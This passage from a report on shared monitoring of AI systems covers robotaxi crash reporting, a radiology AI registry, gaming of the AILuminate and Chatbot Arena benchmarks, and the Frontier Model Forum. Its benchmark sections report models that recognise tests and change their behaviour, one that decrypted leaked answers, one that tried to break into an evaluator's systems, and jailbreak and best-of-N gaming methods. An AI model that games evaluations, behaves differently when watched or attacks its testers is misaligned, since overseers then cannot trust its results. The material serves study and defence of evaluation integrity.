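Companies can still withhold some of the most informative details from the public. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, supports the order but objects that companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed to handle, and the written account of the crash. Without these details, outsiders may know that a crash occurred but have little idea why.

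The order does not require companies to report mileage, so its crash counts cannot be used to rank them by safety. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers, shows how much work it takes to calculate even one company's crash rate. The researchers took reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates. They then removed about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash occurred.

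That left 736 crashes, many of them minor. Until the 2025 changes, companies had to count it as a crash when a robotaxi scraped its underside while turning into a car park, which a human driver would rarely report to the police. The researchers estimated that people would typically have reported only 22% of the 736. Of that 22%, 89 crashes involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, ten Zoox and ten other companies.

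Waymo was the only company to provide its driverless mileage, so these numbers cannot show whether Cruise was safer. Cruise would have the lower crash rate only if its vehicles had driven more than 56% as many miles as Waymo's. Waymo's vehicles had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. This result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report, so a stricter standard for what counts as a crash would make Waymo look safer.

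Even complete mileage data would not be enough to compare companies. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, so a company's record depends partly on where it operates. Some companies also misreported their vehicles' type of automation, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the errors.

Data reported under the order identify the company and show whether the system was on, but not how much people used it. PARTS can account for use, but it lacks data on whether the feature was on and withholds the company's name. A regulator comparing AI systems would need all three pieces of information, and could avoid much of the work that IIHS had to do by requiring usage counts from the start.

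### Why companies guard richer crash data

Self-driving companies also hold sensor recordings of crashes and near misses, which would help rivals and researchers much more than a count of incidents. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), a Cornell-led study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 employees who work with such data at self-driving companies about why the companies rarely share it.

One reason is that crash datasets are expensive to prepare and contain much of what a company has learned about making its vehicles safer. Sharing them can cause political disputes even between teams in the same company. The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something that belongs to the public. The airlines, by contrast, agreed not to compete on safety. Twelve interviewees are too few to represent the whole industry, but their account is consistent with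 how little the companies disclose.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest working out which safety knowledge should be public and which can stay private, building tools that make the public part easier to share, and helping companies with the cost of preparing it. A company might, for example, keep its recordings private but describe a dangerous situation in enough detail for others to recreate it.

PARTS asks its members for much less. A list of the cars with automatic braking reveals almost nothing about how the software recognises a pedestrian. The carmakers' willingness to share it is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would share their logs, which are more like the crash recordings. The partnership is now exploring wider use of data that cars transmit while driving, which could show whether a feature was on when a car crashed. Sharing that data would be a harder test of the carmakers'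 trust in the partnership.

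## A radiology registry that monitors AI tools in hospitals

PARTS relies on manufacturers for data about their own products. Hospitals that use AI to read medical scans can pool data without the manufacturers' help, because they have both the tools' outputs and the radiologists' reports on the same scans. In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (2024), a US professional society, launched a registry for this purpose called Assess-AI. Hospitals and clinics can use it to track how their AI tools perform and compare the results with those of other sites that use the same or similar products.

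Hospitals need this monitoring because a tool that did well in the tests for regulatory clearance may do worse on their own patients and scanners. US rules do not require continuous monitoring in radiology, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024.

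### How one scan passes through the registry

When a patient has a CT scan of the head in an emergency department after a fall, an AI tool may check the scan for bleeding inside the skull and alert the radiologist if it finds any. The radiologist then reads the scan and writes a report.

ACR Connect, a program that runs on the hospital's own computers, collects the tool's answer, the text of the report, the patient's age and sex, and details of the scan such as the make of the scanner. It helps the hospital remove identifying details, and staff can preview the data before sending it. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the only protected health information the registry requires is the date of the scan.

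The report is free text, so the registry gives it to a language model with a question asking whether the radiologist reported a bleed. The model answers "positive" or "negative". The College calls this answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. If the model's answer matches the tool's, the case is concordant.

The hospital sees the results on a dashboard that the College updates monthly. The dashboard shows the hospital's concordance rate for a particular tool next to the national rate and its 95% confidence interval (Stjepanovic, 2025, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*). Hospitals can also compare themselves with sites of a similar type or in the same region, but they cannot see another organisation's results.

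If discordant cases become more common, staff working behind the hospital's firewall can match them to real patients. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes a local program that shows the scan, the report and the tool's answer together, so that a reviewer can work out what went wrong and send feedback to the registry.

The College published a technical article on this design in its journal in 2026. The College's announcement (American College of Radiology, 2026) lists 12 uses the registry supports, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and broken necks, but gives no concordance rates and no evidence that the registry has improved care. The best evidence on the method comes from researchers who have tried it elsewhere.

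### Can a language model read the reports?

Two teams tested this approach on brain bleeds and got different results. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) studied 332,809 head scans from 37 US practices that used an Aidoc tool. Radiologists reviewed 200 of the cases and found that all the reports ChatGPT had labelled positive were positive, and 98.8% of those it had labelled negative were negative.

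In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models on the reports for 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. A Viz.ai tool had checked the scans for bleeding. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports and found 14% too vague or incomplete to classify, for instance because the report said only that nothing had changed. The models also often mistook scalp swelling for bleeding inside the skull.

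The choice of language model affected the Viz.ai tool's measured performance. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the tool scored 0.522 against GPT-4o's reading of the reports and 0.571 against the majority vote of all nine models.

Flanders and colleagues mostly checked cases where the models and the tool disagreed, so the 14% probably overstates how often ordinary reports are vague. Rohren and colleagues had also refined their question on other reports beforehand. Careful testing can probably keep the overall rate of reading errors low, but the errors will still be concentrated among the disagreements, the cases a hospital most wants to investigate.

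### Why agreement is not accuracy

Even a perfect reading of the report shows only what the radiologist concluded, which may be wrong. The radiologist may also have seen the tool's answer before reaching a conclusion, as was possible in the study by Flanders and colleagues.

In a hypothetical group of 500 patients with brain bleeds, the tool finds 450 and misses 50, so its true miss rate is 10%. The radiologists report all 450 flagged bleeds and find some of the other 50. The table compares radiologists who check the unflagged scans carefully with radiologists who have come to trust the tool too much.

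| | Careful radiologists | Over-trusting radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds they find among the 50 the tool missed | 40 | 20 |
| Total bleeds in the reports | 490 | 470 |
| Tool's measured miss rate | 40 / 490 = 8.2% | 20 / 470 = 4.3% |
| Tool's true miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Bleeds that nobody reports | 10 | 30 |

In the second case, the tool appears to miss half as many bleeds, although it has not changed and three times as many patients go home with an unreported bleed. If the radiologists copied the tool every time, its measured miss rate would be zero.

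Investigating discordant cases does not solve this, because a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist miss counts as agreement. It is easier to catch a bleed that the tool flags and the radiologist misses. In the sample that Rohren and colleagues reviewed, the tool had flagged every scan, and radiologists using it missed 6.4% of the bleeds. An automatic comparison would have recorded those bleeds as the tool's false alarms, but a reviewer who opened the discordant cases could see that the tool was right.

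Some evidence suggests that AI answers influence doctors in this way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainee radiologists judged invented breast-imaging cases, each shown with an AI risk estimate. They recommended the right management in 84.0% of cases when the estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it did not. The more experienced trainees scored almost the same either way (90.7% and 89.3%), so the size of the effect probably depends on who reads the scans.

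In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tracked how often staff at two UK hospital groups accepted an AI tool's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed flat at one group, but at the other the fitted trend rose from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth session. The staff may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped checking it. The study could not distinguish these explanations because it had no independent answers to compare with the tool's findings. The rise is only a warning sign, because each group had just four readers and no single reader showed a statistically clear change.

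The overall concordance rate is also flawed because most scans are normal. If 5% of scans show a bleed, a tool that never flagged anything would still agree with accurate reports 95% of the time. A hospital should therefore look at missed bleeds and false alarms separately.

An independent check is the best remedy. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, auditors at a UK teleradiology company looked at each scan before seeing the original report or the AI's output. If a registry asked its members to do this for a small random sample, including cases where the tool and the report agreed, it could estimate how many bleeds both had missed. Auditors also make mistakes and disagree with each other, but the tool's answer would not have influenced their first reading.

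### How drift would show up

A tool's performance can decline as patients or equipment change, a problem known as drift. Coombs and colleagues give the example of a scanner software upgrade that lowers a tool's concordance rate. Staff could filter the results by scanner and software version to find the cause, then raise it with the vendor.

The best argument for pooling these records is probably that one hospital may have too few cases to notice when an AI tool gets worse. Suppose a hospital scans 300 heads a month and 15 show a bleed. If an upgrade doubles the tool's miss rate from 10% to 20%, expected misses rise from 1.5 to three a month, an increase that could easily be chance. Across 20 such hospitals with the same upgrade, expected misses would rise from 30 to 60 a month, which would be hard to overlook.

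A pool also lets researchers compare types of equipment when no single site has all of them. Rohren and colleagues found that the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on others, though the estimate is rough because it is based on 200 reviewed scans.

Comparing a hospital's rate with the national rate can miss drift that affects every hospital. If a vendor releases a worse version to all its customers at once, the national rate falls along with each hospital's own rate, and every site looks normal. Hospitals therefore also need to compare their current results with their past ones, which the registry allows.

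A change in the mix of patients can look like a fault in the tool. Suppose a tool finds 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 3% of scans without one. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, 77% of the tool's alerts will be correct, but if one in 50 does, only 38% will be. Coombs and colleagues suggest using the registry to find out how common a condition is locally, so that staff know how many false alarms to expect.

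FAMOS, the system that Luis and colleagues tested, can look for drift without any reports. It counts how often a tool flags each finding, adjusts for patients' age and sex, and raises an alarm if the odds of a positive answer seem to have doubled or halved. It also looks for unusual images. These methods can detect a change but cannot show whether the tool has become less accurate. The team, which included staff of the company that makes FAMOS, found that the image check picked out 78 of 898 X-rays at one hospital group, and that most of them had real problems such as bad positioning. The team lost the equivalent data from the other group because the platform deleted its raw records after 30 days. A custodian should set a longer retention period before it starts collecting data.

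### Who takes part, who pays and what vendors see

Participation seems to have started slowly. Dana Smetherman, the College's chief executive, said in Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining. A health system can include many hospitals and clinics, so the number of sites may be much larger. The College has room to expand participation, since it already exchanged data with over 40,000 imaging organisations in 2024, according to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (Bizzo, 2024).

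The hospitals pay a fee that ranges from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest. Those that are not already members of the College's group of registries also pay $500 to register. The connection software is free. These are small sums for a hospital, but staff also have to set up the data feeds and investigate discordant cases.

In return, members get the benchmarks and some help showing that they use AI responsibly. Contributing to Assess-AI is one of the criteria for the American College of Radiology's quality recognition programme for sites that use AI. The College's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, also tells practices to monitor their tools and mentions the registry as an example, though it is guidance, not law.

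Coombs and colleagues argue that monitoring records show that a hospital took reasonable care. McGregor worried that a plaintiff's lawyer would use such records against AI companies. Both could be right, since a hospital that recorded a rise in missed bleeds and did nothing would be in a worse legal position than one that paused the tool.

Vendors can obtain performance reports on their deployed products, and the American College of Radiology expects them to use these to improve later versions. The companies whose language models process the radiology reports do not get access to the text. Hospitals see the national rate for the tool they use, and the registry-wide dashboard combines results for all vendors, so a buyer cannot use either to determine which of two products is better.

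Hospitals supply the data, so a vendor cannot keep its product's failures out of the pool. But hospitals also decide whether to join and which of their sites to enrol, and those with good AI oversight are probably more likely to volunteer. The national benchmark may therefore represent well-run departments better than typical ones.

### Monitoring AI without a second opinion

The registry gets radiologists' reports at almost no cost because hospitals need them anyway. A company that uses a general-purpose model to answer customers or write software rarely has an expert do the same work separately, since it usually bought the AI to avoid that work.

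Radiology is starting to face the same problem. In July 2026 the American College of Radiology said it was working to extend Assess-AI to models that draft whole reports. A radiologist who edits a draft starts from the AI's answer, so agreement between the draft and the final report is even weaker evidence of accuracy. The College also helped found the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists grade such models on embargoed data.

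*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers what would happen if no radiologist read the X-rays that an AI classified as normal. Hospitals could no longer audit the AI by looking for cases where it and a radiologist disagreed, and reports of harm would probably be too rare to replace those audits. The paper suggests that radiologists report on a random sample of these X-rays instead.

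Companies that use general-purpose AI could do the same by giving experts a random sample of tasks to complete before they see the AI's answers. By the rule of three, 300 reviews without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Ten companies using the same model for the same job could review 30 tasks each, if the model fails about equally often at all of them. Sampling would not work for a failure that happens once in a million sessions, because nobody could afford the three million expert reviews needed to rule it out.

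Cheaper substitutes exist, but they are less reliable. The College's practice parameter suggests monitoring how often radiologists override a tool, and a company could count how often its staff correct an AI's drafts. That number would fall if the AI improved, but also if the staff stopped reading carefully. A second AI model could check every answer, but it may have the same weakness it is meant to detect, as tests by Wang and colleagues suggest.

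With some jobs, it eventually becomes clear whether the work was done correctly, even without an expert to check it. A supplier complains if an agent pays the wrong account, and engineers have to undo code that breaks a product. A pool run by deployers would do best to start with jobs like these and to ask one narrow question about each, as Assess-AI does. Many companies could answer "Did the agent pay the right supplier?" in the same way, which is not true of a broad question like "Was the assistant helpful?"

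## Shared AI benchmarks and how they are gamed

Companies that use chatbots and agents have nothing like a radiologist's report to check answers against, so they often choose between systems using benchmarks, standard tests that score every system in the same way. A benchmark that competitors share is an evaluation corpus, and each competitor wants a good score whether or not its system has improved. The industry consortium MLCommons tries to prevent gaming by keeping the questions for its AILuminate test secret. The website Chatbot Arena relies on the public to ask new questions and judge the answers.

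### What AILuminate contains and who wrote it

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous, illegal or otherwise unacceptable answers. MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of an effort to compare the speed of AI systems, developed it through a working group open to anyone. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part, along with universities and safety organisations.

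*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which covers 12 kinds of hazard. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are non-physical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice (on health, law, finance and elections), count as hazards only in some settings, such as a chatbot for children.

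MLCommons commissioned the AILuminate prompts from suppliers rather than pooling data from the AI companies in the working group. It considered more than 25 candidates, invited six to submit full proposals and hired three, which wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts. MLCommons owns the prompts, and its contracts stop the suppliers from licensing them to anyone else. The AI companies share staff time, some of the cost and an agreed definition of a bad answer, but no logs or incident reports. Ghosh and colleagues thought that privacy would make it almost impossible to use real conversations.

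Version 1.0 has a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 per hazard. MLCommons drew both at random from the same collection, so developers can learn what the test is like without seeing the official prompts. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons uses the official set for grading, keeps it secret, and holds reserve prompts that it can swap in.

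Some of the prompts imitate a person who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate someone who tries a simple excuse, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, and each test consists of one message and one answer, although attackers adapt. In a related study, the testing company PRISM Eval repeatedly adjusted its attack prompts and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but every model tested became less safe when given jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

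AILuminate has since grown into a family of tests. In January 2026 the safety test was still at v1.0, and MLCommons also had a draft jailbreak test, v0.5, which covered unnamed models. By May the safety test was available in English, French and Chinese, and the tests together had 59,624 prompts and results for 109 models. MLCommons was also developing a test for agents.

### How AILuminate grades answers

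AILuminate uses several language models to assess whether each answer violates its written standard, and people check a small sample. To train some of these models, MLCommons hired two companies to label chatbots' answers, with three people voting on each. MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their results. A developer that knew this could build the same models into its chatbot and block exactly the answers they would mark as violations.

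The score is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. An "Excellent" system must score no more than 0.1%, and the other grades depend on a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The last column of the table assumes a reference score of 1%.

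| Grade | Rate of violating answers | Violations allowed in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | 13 to 60 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 360 or more |

MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few bad answers as possible, so they wrongly mark many acceptable ones as bad. They make the same kind of mistake when grading the reference system, which partly cancels the bias. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues warn that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

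A chatbot that refused every request would get an "Excellent", so the grades' reliability depends heavily on the rules for developers. Developers that publish grades may not study the hazard categories and then tune a system to selectively refuse questions about them. The advertised product must have the same model, standing instructions and safety filters as the one MLCommons tested. Developers must also label results from retired versions as obsolete. MLCommons can check compliance by technical means and ask for periodic declarations. It can publicly correct a company that breaks the rules, restrict its use of the AILuminate trademarks or ban it permanently.

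The rule about matching the tested product is the easiest to enforce, because MLCommons could buy the product and test it again. The rule against selective refusal is much harder to enforce, because ordinary safety training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public site later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors. It gives each AI model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

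π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, ignoring ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also sampled 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in few battles. They had a stake in the result, but they also had access to data that most outsiders lack.

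"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten, and academic labs had tested none. A company could publish its best score and keep the others private. The site also did not guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

Private testing gives a company data as well as scores. A company that runs its model on its own computers receives every question visitors ask it, while one whose model is hosted elsewhere could request only 20% of the data from its own battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

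In its reply, Arena, which runs the site, denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, including vision models.

Arena also objected to a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, and put the figure at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, to which they attribute 8.9%, separately from open-weight models, at 29.7%. The two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

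### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a company submits several variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,200. Each measured score is a little too high or too low because it comes from a limited number of votes. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of *N* scores will on average be

1,200 + 11 × *m*

where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a standard bell curve.

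| Variants tested | *m* | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,222 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,225 |

With 27 variants, the company gains 22 points without improving anything. A rival that submitted only one model, with a true score of 1,210, would probably rank lower.

An error of 11 points is realistic. Cohere secretly submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is true, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes its best score.

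The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulations. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because more votes mean smaller errors.

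Arena also argued that new votes soon remove the bias. If the winner's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, and the next 2,000 votes average to its true score, the excess falls to about seven points. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the winner's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. It would be simpler to count only the votes cast after the company chose its winner.

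New votes cannot correct for a company choosing the variant that best suits Arena's visitors. Cohere submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in its internal tests, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that gap is probably luck, but some may reflect what visitors actually prefer. Arena sees helping companies find their best model as a benefit of the site, which is reasonable if visitors want the same things as other users.

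Selection is more worrying in a safety test with a pass mark. A chatbot whose true rate of violating answers on AILuminate was 0.12%, slightly too high for an "Excellent", would produce an average of 14.4 violations in 12,000 answers. About 32% of the time, though, it would produce 12 or fewer by chance and earn the grade. If a developer tested ten such variants and their results varied independently, there would be a 98% chance that at least one passed. Ghosh and colleagues list a strict limit on the number of evaluations among the safeguards that version 1.0 did not adopt.

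### Training on the test

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. A developer can add the material on purpose or collect it by accident from websites where someone has posted the questions. Arena should be less vulnerable than a fixed test because its visitors keep asking new questions, but they also repeat old ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

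To estimate how much a company could gain from Arena's data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, giving each the same amount of training but a different share of Arena conversations. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

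| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. Arena rightly pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues partly answer this with evidence that ArenaHard results closely track Arena's rankings (a correlation of 98.6%), but that relationship might not hold for a model trained on Arena's own data. Some of the gain could also be a real improvement in conversation, which MMLU does not measure. The experiment is good evidence that access to a benchmark's data is valuable, but it does not prove that any company used the data this way.

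A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test, even if its developer kept them out of its training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem in BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online. Answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted its answers.

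### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, can make a test's results unreliable even if the test has never leaked and the developer has not cheated.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no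 evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within months.

A model that suspects a test may still behave normally, so these rates do not show how far the scores are wrong. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving this unclear. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that test awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little in the company's report about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

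Other evidence on the effect is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

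peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong post, found a large effect in a small experiment. The test gave a model an obvious opportunity to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one test environment.

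Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is. In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where agents on long tasks ran into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the tests. The gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

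Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. An agent told that a test measures persistence, for example, might continue past a warning that would stop it in real work. A custodian therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, since the error may go either way and vary between models.

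Models may also attack the test itself. UK AISI mistakenly made one cybersecurity evaluation impossible to solve. A model taking it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt triggered a security alert, though AISI reports no damage. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats the number of cases found as a minimum.

### Which defences work

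MLCommons has thought about gaming more systematically than most. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) catalogues ways benchmarks mislead people and grew out of problems that the builders of AILuminate found in their 2024 prototype. Several of its safeguards are useful, but each leaves a gap.

If the questions are hidden, a developer can't train on them in advance. But many companies run their models only on their own computers, so the custodian has to send them the questions. A company could then find thousands of dangerous-sounding prompts in its logs and train on them before the next round. Ghosh and colleagues recognise that a benchmark can fail this way. The custodian could prevent it by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would have to hand over the model, its most valuable asset. A contract that forbids the developer to keep the prompts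 is more realistic, though harder to check.

Rotating the prompts limits the damage from a leak and can also reveal one. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 0.5% of the old prompts but 2% of 1,000 new ones. At the old rate, it would fail about five of the new prompts, but it failed 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. If other chatbots do equally well on both sets, the new prompts are probably no harder, and contamination is the likely explanation. Creating replacements by rebuilding real incidents, as Wang and colleagues did, takes few resources but needs a steady supply of detailed reports.

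Limits on submissions directly address the best-of-*N* problem. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena allow each provider perhaps three variants at a time and publish every score permanently. Arena instead planned to state explicitly that providers may test multiple variants, and said it publishes results only for models the public can use. A custodian that wanted to keep unreleased models confidential could let developers experiment freely on practice questions, then give each finished product one official run on hidden questions. Developers would still have to declare their variants honestly, because one company could submit several models under different names.

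None of these measures stops a model from recognising a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a set of tools and transcripts, measures how well models spot evaluations and how easy individual benchmarks are to spot. A custodian can at least use it to check how obvious its tests are, and could then rewrite or drop the most obvious questions.

Tests drawn from real use are the most promising answer to evaluation awareness, because the model that Williams and colleagues questioned rarely mistook real conversations for tests. But privacy limits what companies can share, and Arena shows that tests built from real questions can still be unrepresentative or unfair. One sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Companies could also game the scores by choosing among model variants.

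The best way to check a benchmark is to see whether its scores predict behaviour in real use, as PARTS did when it compared carmakers' braking tests with crashes. OpenAI has started tracking the gap between its safety test results and its models' behaviour in production. Other companies hold similar evidence about their own systems, so a pool's organisers could ask them for these comparisons even if they refused to share the underlying conversations.

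### When contributors know the questions

AILuminate pays outsiders to write its test prompts. If AI companies supplied the prompts, each company would know some of them in advance.

Suppose ten companies each contribute 100 questions, and every system normally fails 10% of each set. A company that trains its system to pass all of its own questions will still fail 90 of the 1,000, so its failure rate falls only from 10% to 9%. If that company had supplied half of the questions, the same training would cut its failure rate to 5%. The custodian should therefore cap each member's share of the questions.

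It could also leave a company's own questions out of its score, but this gives members a reason to contribute questions that their rivals find unusually hard. If one of the ten picks 100 questions that its rivals fail 40% of the time, its own failure rate stays at 10% while theirs rises to 13.3%. Lenders have distorted shared data for similar reasons. To remove this advantage, the custodian can compare any two companies using only the 800 questions that neither supplied. But these comparisons may not produce a single ranking.

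Contributions could also serve as raw material for new tests. The custodian, or a contractor like AILuminate's suppliers, could keep the hazard from a real incident but change the task, files and tools, then try the new version on several systems before using it. The contributor would know what kind of failure to expect but not the exact question. If its system handles the new versions as well as the original, the contributor has probably fixed the fault and not just memorised the answer.

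A company's results on its own incidents are still worth collecting because they show whether it has fixed the faults it reported. However, public rankings should exclude these results, because otherwise a company could improve its position by reporting only failures it had already fixed.

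## The Frontier Model Forum's exchange between leading AI developers

Several large developers already privately exchange information that could be used to test deployed AI systems. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to these models, which makes the Forum the closest thing to a working data pool among the largest AI developers.

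### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary, members-only scheme. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scheme's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It had also tried a simpler form of sharing, notifying researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

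The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column of the table is an inference about what a contributor risks by sharing each one.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What the contributor might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways around safeguards | Weaknesses in its own product |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces they leave | Fairly little |
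| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously | How advanced an unreleased model is |

The exchange is deliberately limited to information for managing serious risks to national security and public safety, so an ordinary failure, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier, would probably not qualify.

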